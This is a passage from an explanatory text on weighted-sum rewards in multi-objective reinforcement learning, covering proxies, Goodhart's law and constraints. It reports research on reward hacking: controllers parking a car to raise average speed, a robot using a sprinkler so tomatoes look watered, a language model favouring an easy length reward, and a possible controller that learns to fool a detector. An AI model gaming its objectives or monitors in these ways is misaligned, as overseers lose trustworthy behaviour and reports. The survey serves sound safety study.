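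A graph with efficiency on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one shows why. Each plan is a point, and all the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. Choosing the highest total means sliding this line away from zero as far as it can go while still touching a plan. Because the line is straight, it only ever stops at points that stick out. Plan 2 sits in a dent, because the straight line from plan 1 to plan 3 passes outside it, through (0.5, 0.5). If plan 2 scored 0.55 on both attributes, it would stick out slightly and win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

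*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) analyses this limit for optimisation problems in general. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) argues that it is also a fundamental limit on learning controllers.

When a controller only ranks plans, the designer can often fix the problem by applying a concave function to the scores. Taking the square root of every score leaves plans 1 and 3 unchanged and raises plan 2 to about 0.63 on both attributes, so plan 2 now wins for any w between 0.37 and 0.63. The square root makes the first gains on each attribute count for more than later ones, which may well be what the operators intended.

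### Ten treasures, two policies

A simulated world called Deep Sea Treasure is the usual test of this weakness in learning controllers. A submarine searches for one of ten treasures, which are more valuable the farther away they are, and receives a penalty for every step. The quickest route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, so there are ten good policies. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained controllers with 11 sets of weights and obtained only two of the ten policies, one that went to the nearest treasure and one that went to the most valuable. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), Shah and Jeewa ran a similar test with 11 sets of weights and also found two.

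This result follows from the treasures' scores. With the discounting that Shah and Jeewa used, the nearest treasure scores 1 for value and −1 for time, and the farthest scores 18.61 and −8.64. If w is the weight on time, the two policies tie when 17.61 × (1 − w) = 7.64 × w, or w ≈ 0.70. As w increases from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the submarine therefore goes to the farthest treasure seven times and the nearest four times, which is the split Van Moffaert and colleagues reported. No weight selects any of the other eight treasures, because they lie in the dent.

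Hypervolume, a common quality measure, almost hides the problem. It is the area of score combinations that at least one discovered policy can match or beat. In Shah and Jeewa's test, the two extreme policies reached 97% of the full front's hypervolume, although they left out eight of the ten trade-offs. A designer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the weights had worked well.

Both teams also tried Chebyshev scalarization, which finds each option's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and picks the option with the smallest one. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on both attributes, plan 2 has a largest shortfall of 0.3 and the other two plans have 0.5, so the formula picks plan 2. The formula can pick options in a dent, but training may still fail to find them. Van Moffaert and colleagues found eight of the ten treasures with it. Shah and Jeewa found only three,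 and their controllers often learned a good policy during training and then lost it. In a second world with three objectives and an unknown front, the plain weighted sum found more policies than the Chebyshev formula.

Pareto Q-learning performed best in Deep Sea Treasure, finding nine of the ten policies. It stores a set of trade-offs for each action instead of a single total. Shah and Jeewa could not run it in the second world because the table that holds these sets would have been too large.

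Evenly spaced weights can cover the front poorly even when it has no dents. Suppose the front follows the curve safety = 1 − efficiency², which bulges outwards everywhere. If w is the weight on efficiency and 1 − w the weight on safety, the best efficiency is w/(2 × (1 − w)), up to a maximum of 1. Of 11 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, five give an efficiency of a third or less, four give exactly 1, and the other two give 0.5 and 0.75.

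### Two regions to watch

In Deep Sea Treasure, nobody has said which of the ten policies is the right one. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task where the goal is exact and weights still can't produce it. A controller, which could be steering a patrol robot, moves between three places:

- From R0, it must go to R1 or R2.
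- From R1, it can stay or go back to R0.
- From R2, it can stay or go back to R0.

The controller must spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. The best it can do is therefore a third of its time in each of the three. It can achieve this by flipping a coin at every step to choose between the two permitted moves.

To train this behaviour with a weighted sum, the designer gives 1 point for each step in R0, w1 points for each step in R1 and w2 points for each step in R2. Only ratios matter, so fixing the first weight at 1 rules nothing out. These are the possible outcomes:

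| w1 | w2 | Best policy | Time in R0 | Time in R1 | Time in R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | return to R0 every second step | 1/2 | 1/2 shared with R2 | 1/2 shared with R1 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | stay in R1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | stay in R1 or stay in R2 | 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 | every policy ties | any | any | any |

When both weights are below 1, R0 gives the highest reward, but the controller can't stay there for two steps in a row, so it spends half its time there. The other two regions together need two-thirds of its time and get only half, so at least one falls short. When the larger weight is above 1, the controller goes to the region with that weight and never leaves. If both weights are equal and above 1, it settles in one of the two regions, since moving to the other means a step in R0 at a lower reward.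 If w1 is exactly 1 and w2 is lower, it may divide its time between R0 and R1 in any way, but it never visits R2.

The only remaining case is equal weights of 1. Every step then earns 1 point wherever the controller is, so every policy has the same total. The coin-flipping policy is optimal, but so is staying in R1 forever, and the objective gives the training algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

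Making small adjustments to the weights doesn't help either. With w2 at 0.9, raising w1 from 0.99 to 1.01 increases the share of time spent in R1 from half to all, and R2 gets none at either setting. A designer who tunes by trial would see the behaviour jump from one failure to another and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that a value in between would work. Applying a curve such as the square root to the scores has no effect, because each step scores either 0 or 1 for a region, and the square root leaves both unchanged.

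A controller can also do the task without randomness if it remembers its last few moves. It could repeat the cycle R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, R0, which also spends a third of the time in each place. The weighted sum fails to single out this cycle for the same reason as before. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the weights keep changing while the controller runs. Their weights are Lagrange multipliers, and a region's multiplier rises when the controller neglects that region.

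### A coin fills the dent

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, seem to contradict this. They prove that if a policy may choose its actions at random, the set of expected total rewards that policies can attain is convex, meaning it has no dents. Every point on the Pareto front then has the highest weighted sum under some set of weights. Their proof covers controllers with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. They note that older mathematics on constrained decision problems already implied the result, though researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular.

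Choosing between plans at random removes the dent. In the grid example, a controller that flips a coin each hour between plans 1 and 3 has an expected score of 0.5 on both attributes. Plan 2 scores 0.4 on both, so it is no longer on the front once coin flips are allowed. For the submarine, a suitable mixture of trips to the nearest and farthest treasures matches the expected time score of any treasure in between and has a higher expected value score. The seventh-closest treasure, for example, scores 6.78 for value and −7.46 for time. Going to the farthest treasure on about 85% of trips and to the nearest on the rest gives the same expected time score and about 15.9 for value.

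This solves the weighted sum's problem only if a good average is enough. It is enough for the patrol task, where only average scores matter. But a grid operator who likes plan 2 may want every hour to be tolerably safe, and no hour is when a coin flip chooses between plans 1 and 3.

Even where averages are good enough, the theorem says only that the right policy comes first under some weights, and it may have to share first place. Lu and colleagues use a small example with two states, two actions and two objectives. Working out its totals from the first state gives three policies on the front that involve no randomness:

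| Policy | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Weights on objective 1 that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8.5 | below 1/6 |
| B | 6.5 | 8 | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| C | 12.5 | 2 | above 1/2 |

The rest of the front consists of the straight edges from A to B and from B to C, which only randomised policies reach. Suppose the designer wants the midpoint between B and C, which scores 9.5 and 5. At a weight of exactly 1/2 it totals 7.25, but so do B, C and everything else on that edge. At 0.49 B has the highest total, and at 0.51 C does. Almost all weights therefore select a corner, and the two exceptions, one for each edge, leave the choice among tied policies to chance.

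Calvo-Fullana's patrol robot is in the same position. Its coin-flipping policy has the highest total when both weights are 1, as expected from the theorem, but every other policy has the same total. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a general reason to expect such ties. For any weighted sum, at least one of the best policies is non-random, but tasks with requirements often need a randomised policy. If some weights give that randomised policy the highest total, at least one non-random policy must tie with it.

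Lu and colleagues propose breaking the ties with a small bonus for unpredictable actions. The bonus rounds off the straight edges, so each set of weights has a single best trade-off, which shifts only a little when the weights change a little. On four simulated walking and running robots, their algorithm scored higher than earlier ones that used weighted sums. The bonus would also solve the patrol task at equal weights of 1, since flipping a fair coin at every step is the most unpredictable policy. This is partly luck, because if the task required 40% of the time in R1 and 20% in R2, the designer would have to search for other weights.

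The drawback of the bonus is that it changes the objective. Lu and colleagues compared bonuses of different sizes on one of the four robots and found that the largest lowered the robot's final score. Operators of a reactor or a substation may also dislike rewarding a controller for being unpredictable, because they need to know what it will do next.

### When the easy objective wins

Training can go wrong even when suitable weights exist, because a learning algorithm improves first at whatever is easiest. For example, in *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length reward is much easier to earn. In one model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while the correctness score fell.

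Liu and colleagues then tried to restore the balance by changing the weights. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the share of overlong responses changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. This suggests that behaviour barely responded to the weights over a wide range and then shifted, which is a fairer reading than the paper's claim that models often maximise the easier reward regardless of the weights.

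GRPO, a popular training algorithm that they tested, can cancel a weight altogether. It generates several answers to each question, adds up each answer's weighted rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, and two of them are short. With a weight of w on being short, the totals are w, w, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both w/2, so the short answers get +1 and the long ones −1 for any positive w, and on that question a weight of 0.01 pushes the model towards short answers as hard as a weight of 1.

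This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' alternative, GDPO, also responded weakly to the first two reductions, even though it normalises each reward separately before applying the weights.

What worked better was to give the length reward only when the answer was correct. These are the results for the same model on AIME with GDPO:

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
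|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, the model became slightly worse on AIME, although it improved on the four other sets of mathematics problems. The conditional reward multiplies the two scores, like the interaction term for the two cooling pumps, so it is no longer a weighted sum. A wrong answer now earns nothing, even if it is short.

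This study didn't test plant control, so the result may not carry over in detail. But objectives for physical controllers also mix terms that are easy to learn, such as moving a valve smoothly, with hard ones, such as recovering from a rare fault.

### Why a sum can't hold a risk below a limit

Safety rules often set a limit on a probability, such as "the chance of a fire this year must not exceed 1%". Although the limit is a problem for a weighted sum, the probability itself is easy to include. If the reward deducts points only for the first fire of the year, the expected deduction is the probability of at least one fire multiplied by the penalty.

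Take two plans, with gains in arbitrary units:

- Plan A gains 10 and carries a 0.8% risk of fire.
- Plan B gains 12 and carries a 1.2% risk.

With a limit of 1%, the operator must choose A. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the line will be out of service, in which case neither plan goes ahead and there is no gain or risk. The overall risk falls to 0.4% for A and 0.6% for B. Both are within the limit, so the operator should choose B for its higher gain.

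No fire penalty C produces both choices. In the first case, A scores 10 − 0.008C and B scores 12 − 0.012C, so A scores higher only if C is above 500. In the second case, every number is half as large, so B scores higher only if C is below 500. The operator's choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which requires the order of two plans to stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of the same alternative. By their theorem, no assignment of utilities to outcomes, including a weighted sum, can reproduce these choices.

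A defender of expected utility would say that the limit is at fault. Suppose the operator commits to B while the line's status is uncertain, and then learns that the line is in service. The risk of B is now 1.2%, so the rule requires a switch to A. The operator has changed plans after learning something that was always one of the two possibilities and that makes no difference to how A compares with B. This is a fair objection to a carelessly written limit, and it means that a regulator has to specify when the operator should assess the risk, but it doesn't show that regulators should give up limits. A limit also protects people who bear the risk and get none of the gain, which a sum doesn't do if a large enough gain can outweigh any risk.

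Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a single reward can be difficult or impossible to write when a controller serves several people and its designers want a fair result.

### Is one reward enough in principle?

These examples bear on a wider dispute about whether a single number can express every goal. Silver, Singh and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a reward is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Vamplew, who had criticised weighted sums in 2008, replied with several colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They accepted the focus on reward but argued that a system with a separate reward for each objective is a better model of intelligence, and a safer basis for advanced AI, than one with a single reward.

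The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson, Vamplew and colleagues grant that the value a user gets from a policy is ultimately a single number. But they object that designers sometimes can't or shouldn't specify this number when the controller has to learn, because users' preferences may still be unknown or may change later.

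A single total also gives people less information for judging the controller. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that breaks a vase. If asked what would have happened had it swerved, a robot with one combined objective can report only that its expected value would have been 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. Its owner might find that risk acceptable and see that the weights were wrong. The owner might also think that the robot had overestimated the risk, which would need a different fix.

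In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences a single reward, added up over time, can represent. The preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth one about time. Roughly, the fifth condition is that adding the same step to the start of two possible futures can only multiply the difference in value between them by a factor that depends on that step.

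The limit on fire risk fails the independence condition, so no single reward can represent it. The patrol task fails the condition about time if we read it as a requirement on each long run. An extra hour in R1 is valuable if the robot has neglected R1 and worth little if it has just spent a week there, so the value of a future depends on what came before it.

Designers can sometimes avoid this second failure by giving the controller more to observe. If the patrol robot keeps a running count of its time in each region, its reward can deduct points whenever a region's share falls below a third. A single reward then expresses the task, and a training algorithm can learn from it. But the value of a step in R1 now depends on the count, which is impossible with a fixed weight on time in R1.

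## What happens when the weighted terms are proxies?

The examples so far have assumed that each score measures what the designers care about. Often no sensor can measure that. Suppose the transformer's designers want to protect its copper windings from heat damage, but the only thermometer is in the surrounding oil. They base the safety score on the oil's temperature, which is a proxy for the windings' temperature.

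Oil temperature is a good proxy for winding temperature under steady load. In a simplified transformer, the windings run 20 °C hotter than the oil at full load, and this gap grows with the square of the load. The windings heat up within minutes, while the oil takes hours. If the price of electricity alternates between high and low every half-hour, a controller trained on the weighted sum could learn to run at 140% of full load when the price is high and at 20% when it is low. The squared loads average (1.96 + 0.04)/2 = 1, so the oil stays about as warm as under steady full load, and the safety score barely changes. But in every high-price half-hour, the windings run up to 39 °C hotter than the oil instead of 20 °C.

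### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

This is specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which the controller scores well on the written objective but fails the intended one. Despite the name, it requires no intent, because training raises the controller's score and overloading the transformer in bursts is one way to raise it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes cases from simulated games. In one, players trained to hide from seekers ran away forever because the reward had no penalty for leaving the play area. In another, a controller learned to bat the ball back and forth in Pong instead of winning the point.

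The transformer also illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of school grades, which reflect pupils' understanding fairly well until the school pressures them to get good grades. Oil temperature likewise tracks winding temperature as long as nobody chooses the load to keep the oil cool.

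Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb, so it doesn't predict which proxies will fail or how badly. Researchers have since proved more exact results, each under its own assumptions.

### Attributes missing from the sum

An objective can fail even if every measurement in it is accurate, because it may leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, each a separate source of value to the user, and an objective that covers only J < L of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which endlessly optimising any such incomplete objective drives the user's overall utility arbitrarily low.

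An invented maintenance crew shows how this can happen. The crew has 12 hours a day to divide among repairing lines, servicing generators and cutting back trees. The value of each job is the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it, so early hours count for more than later ones. The true objective adds up all three values, but the written one leaves out the trees. The crew starts with most of its time on trees, and a scheduling controller then moves hours to wherever they raise the written objective:

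| Hours on lines | Hours on generators | Hours on trees | Written objective | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.9995 | 5.9995 | 0.001 | 3.58 | −3.32 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the crew was spending too long on trees. The true objective peaks at an equal split and then falls without limit. The final step in the table raises the written objective by less than 0.02 and lowers the true one by 4.6.

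The collapse depends on the jobs sharing one pool of hours. If a separate crew looked after the trees, the controller would gain nothing by neglecting them. The collapse also depends on the logarithm having no lower limit. With square roots instead, the loss would be bounded, and the true objective would fall from 6 at best to 4.9 with no tree-cutting.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the user can do better if the objective can refer to the full state of the world, or if the user can update it over time. A supervisor who reviewed the crew's schedule every week could add tree-cutting to the objective before the lines became overgrown. Another option is to stop optimising early, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm for this. In the table, the best place to stop is the second row, but the written objective doesn't show this because it keeps rising.

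### Is any proxy immune?

A designer might settle for an imperfect proxy if raising it could never lower the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, called such a proxy "unhackable" and found the condition extremely hard to meet. According to the summary of this result by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) in *Correlated Proxies*, a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. A reward that gives every policy the same score is also unhackable, but it gives the controller no basis for choosing between policies.

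Slightly wrong weights are enough to break the condition. Let the true objective be 0.4 × efficiency + 0.6 × safety, and let the designers write 0.5 for both weights. A change of policy that adds 0.11 to efficiency and takes 0.10 from safety has these effects:

- written objective: 0.5 × 0.11 − 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.005
- true objective: 0.4 × 0.11 − 0.6 × 0.10 = −0.016

If two sets of weights have different ratios, some exchange between the attributes raises one weighted total and lowers the other. The controller can game the objective if one of its policies makes this exchange. A controller that can choose any policy, including randomised ones, can usually adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction and so find such a policy.

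Giving a controller fewer options can prevent it from gaming a proxy. The transformer's controller could choose only full load or reduced load, and on a normal day it made the same choice whether its safety weight was 0.5 or 50. The wrong weight therefore did no harm until the heat wave.

Unhackability is a very demanding standard, because a loss of 0.016 violates it just as a total failure does. The result means that designers can't expect to eliminate gaming by finding a clever enough proxy. It doesn't show how much harm a typical faulty proxy will do, which has to be measured in experiments.

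### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks. They trained controllers on the faulty rewards and then evaluated them with a separate reward that stood for the true objective. The tasks were:

- **Traffic.** The controller sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a motorway or where four lanes narrow to one.
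- **COVID response.** Each day, the controller tightens, relaxes or keeps the social-distancing rules, which have five levels. The simulated population resembles that of Austin, Texas, and the controller sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes, the controller decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **Riverraid.** The controller plays an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

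Some of the rewards were misweighted, with the right attributes but the wrong weights. Others used the wrong attributes to capture the same concept as the true reward, such as average speed instead of commute time for congestion. One measured the right thing over too narrow an area, as a city might if it monitored only its motorways and pushed congestion onto local streets.

The team then made the controllers more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest. The last column shows whether the true reward fell as a result:

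| Task | Fault in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong attributes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Narrow scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Penalty on harm to health too small | Misweighting | No |
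| COVID | Political cost left out | Wrong attributes | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong attributes | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Wrong attributes | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, because larger networks switched to a different strategy instead of doing slightly worse at the old one. Tests on small networks would have given little warning.

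Increasing other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the traffic controller could set its acceleration more finely, the written reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the COVID task, a higher rate of random testing gave the controller more accurate information about infections but slightly lowered the true reward.

### The car that never merges

The clearest of these failures occurred on the motorway ramp, where the true reward favoured short commutes and the faulty reward used the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones kept the self-driving car stopped on the ramp. The cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed rose.

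Some invented numbers show how the two measures come apart. Say that 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, each with 3 km to go. If the car merges, it averages 20 m/s and the others slow from 30 to 27 m/s:

| | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 26.7 m/s | 113 seconds |
| The car has waited 5 minutes | 28.5 m/s | 110 seconds so far |
| The car has waited an hour | 28.5 m/s | 275 seconds so far |

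Parking the car scores better on average speed at every moment, but after about six minutes it scores worse on commute time, and it keeps getting worse. This is another case of compensation. The car's delay can grow without limit, but its speed can't fall below zero, so one stationary car can lower the average only so far, and faster traffic elsewhere makes up for it. The bell curve in the PRISM controller limited the penalty for overheating in the same way.

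In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which benefited health and the economy. The larger networks failed only on the political cost of imposing rules before the public could see an outbreak, a cost the faulty reward left out. Some governments might prefer the larger networks' policy.

The glucose result is also open to dispute. Pan and colleagues made the patient's expected cost the true objective and health risk the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment cost more than it saved, but many patients would still want it. When Laidlaw and colleagues reused this simulation, they made health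 the true objective and the cost of insulin a prominent part of the proxy.

### Are wrong weights less harmful than wrong attributes?

In the table, misweighting caused harm in one of four cases, wrong attributes in three of four, and narrow scope in its only case. This seems to suggest that designers should worry more about what they measure than about how they weight it, though the evidence is limited.

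Eight cases are too few to compare the two larger groups. If both faults were equally harmful and four of the eight cases went wrong, chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about half the time.

The count also understates the harm from misweighting. The table marks the misweighted Riverraid reward as harmless because larger networks did not lower the true reward. But when Pan and colleagues trained a controller on this reward for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. For the merging task, they label seven of ten controllers trained on a misweighted reward as problematic in their appendix. That reward appears to be the one with too small a penalty on acceleration, which the table also marks as harmless. The labels are based on comparisons between controllers, so they don't prove that the reward made things worse, but they make the table's "No" less certain.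 The misweighting count could reasonably be from one to three out of four.

The cases are also hard to classify. Leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the COVID case could count as an extreme misweighting. The paper and its appendix don't list the numerical weights, so readers can't tell whether the harmless misweightings were mild or severe. A penalty would appear in the table as "too small" whether it was set at 90% or 1% of its proper size.

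In theory, misweighting the right attributes should be a milder fault than using the wrong ones. If every weight is positive, a policy that maximises a weighted sum of the right attributes is on the Pareto front, whereas a sum of the wrong attributes can select a policy that is worse than an available alternative on everything people care about. But bad weights can still select an extreme policy on the front, such as running the transformer at full load through a heat wave.

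The nine cases show that a faulty reward can look harmless with a weak controller and cause harm with a stronger one. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built the faults on purpose and tested them only in simulation. The researchers also found a faulty reward that worked. In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting produced planes that fired less, survived longer and so scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some controllers exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

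### When a good correlation breaks down

Among human drivers, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. Laidlaw and colleagues built a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

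The definition excludes objectives unrelated to the true one. It also provides a natural threshold for failure, below which the designers would have done better to keep the base policy. Unlike the stricter standard of being unhackable, it allows the proxy to be badly wrong in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings: the merging, COVID and glucose simulations, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on a learned measure of human preferences. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone pushed the true reward well below the base policy's level. In the tomato world, the robot found a sprinkler that made every tomato appear watered.

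Pan and colleagues had also measured correlations, and found a negative one for average speed in the merging task, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one. The two teams sampled different behaviour: Pan's team used controllers at early and late stages of training, and Laidlaw's used a model of human driving. So a correlation depends on the behaviour that produced the data as well as on the proxy. A grid company that checks its safety score against ten years of operators' logs learns how good the score is when those operators are in charge.

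### Staying close to a trusted policy

If proxies fail in unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to penalise the controller for straying into them. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

The formula measures each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the share of time spent in each combination of state and action. The calculation divides each combination's share under the new policy by its share under the base policy, averages this ratio over the new policy's time, and subtracts 1.

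If the correlation is 0.8, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy with a D of 1.44 must gain at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8 = 0.35 in true reward. In the parked-car example, if human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends half its time there, the ratio for that situation is 500 and D is about 249. Even with a proxy gain of 2, the lower limit on the change in true reward is then about −9.3, so the formula no longer rules out a large loss.

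The designers can therefore train the controller to maximise

proxy reward − λ × √D

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The theorem suggests setting λ to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The theorem assumes that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does. It also doesn't promise an improvement, because the right-hand side may stay below zero.

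These are the median true rewards from five training runs in each setting. Higher is better, and the merging and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
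| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in every setting. In the merging and glucose tasks, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the COVID task it achieved only 11%, presumably because the much better policies differ greatly from what governments did.

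Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares only the two policies' choices of action, whereas D also compares the situations they end up in. The two approaches are equivalent for a language model that answers single prompts, but not for a physical plant. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, yet over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions alone brought no clear improvement over the base policy in the glucose and COVID tasks.

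The main practical difficulty is setting λ. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the one with the highest true reward, but designers usually can't measure the true reward. In the merging task, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one brought the true reward down to about −54,000, nearly as bad as no penalty at all. The formula for λ includes the correlation r, so designers must know the true reward for at least a sample of ordinary behaviour. They could ask experienced operators to score that sample, but the estimate of r would then depend on how accurate the scores were.

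Rare conditions are a harder problem. An hour of extreme heat that occurs once in 100,000 hours has almost no effect on the correlation. A safety score that was accurate in every ordinary hour and completely wrong in extreme heat could still have an r very close to 1, and the penalty calculated from the theorem would then be very weak. The theorem's guarantee covers the average over all hours, so a controller can do very well by that measure and still fail in extreme heat, when safety matters most. The base policy is also little help there if the operators have never faced such heat.

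### Detecting a gamed policy

Trusted controllers can also help people spot a gamed one before deployment. Pan and colleagues built automatic detectors that compare a new controller's actions with those of a trusted controller and raise an alarm if they differ too much. They tested the detectors on five groups of controllers from the traffic and COVID tasks, measuring how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad controller a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

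Every detector scored below 60% on at least one group of controllers. One, based on the average difference in actions, scored 89% on the traffic bottleneck controllers but only 45% on the COVID controllers. Another, based on the range of the differences, scored 88% on COVID but 57% on the traffic reward with too narrow a scope.

This was a first attempt with simple methods, so better detectors may be possible. But a designer with a new plant wouldn't know in advance which detector suits it. A difference from the trusted policy is also ambiguous, because a controller that has found a real improvement will differ too. Adding the detector's score to the training objective would make it another proxy, and Pan and colleagues warn that the controller may then learn to fool the detector.

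### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write some of the rewards that engineers used to write by hand. In Eureka (2023), a language model writes the reward as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), Yang, Tong and colleagues counted how often such rewards went wrong on 20 tasks for a simulated robot hand. They also tested URDP, a later system that combines a language model with a more efficient search for good weights.

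| System | Rewards that led to gaming | Rewards that taught the robot almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP | 4.7% | 12.6% |

One gamed reward came from a task where the hand had to open a pair of scissors. The language model had included a term in the reward for how open the scissors were. The hand learned to hold them slightly open, which earned points at every step, without completing the task.

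These percentages are useful because the faults arose during ordinary reward writing, whereas Pan and colleagues introduced theirs deliberately. They still need independent confirmation, since Yang and colleagues counted the faults themselves in a paper that proposes a competing method. The percentages also come from simulated robot manipulation, so the rates for a power grid or a reactor could be quite different.

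The competing method is designed to remove misleading terms before training. Yang and colleagues trained many policies with randomly chosen weights and used the results to estimate which terms cause success. They then instructed the language model to set the weight of every other term to zero. On six unseen tasks, the robot succeeded 85% of the time on average. When the language model inferred the causal links from the task description instead, the success rate fell to 9%. A term can therefore sound relevant to a task but be useless or harmful in the reward.

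Another test compared the rewards with recordings of people operating a real robot, with 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. Rewards from an unaided language model scored the successful attempt higher in about 54% of pairs, barely better than chance. When the model had the causal information, the figure was about 96%. The improved rewards therefore correlate well with success when people control the robot. Nobody trained a controller on the real robot with these rewards, so we can't tell from this test whether the correlation would hold once a controller was optimised to maximise them.

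Eureka can discard many of its gamed rewards because the simulator separately measures whether the robot completed the task. The designers of the transformer's controller can't check fire safety this way if a fire breaks out only once in five million hours.

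## Does it help to make safety a constraint, a filter or a first priority?

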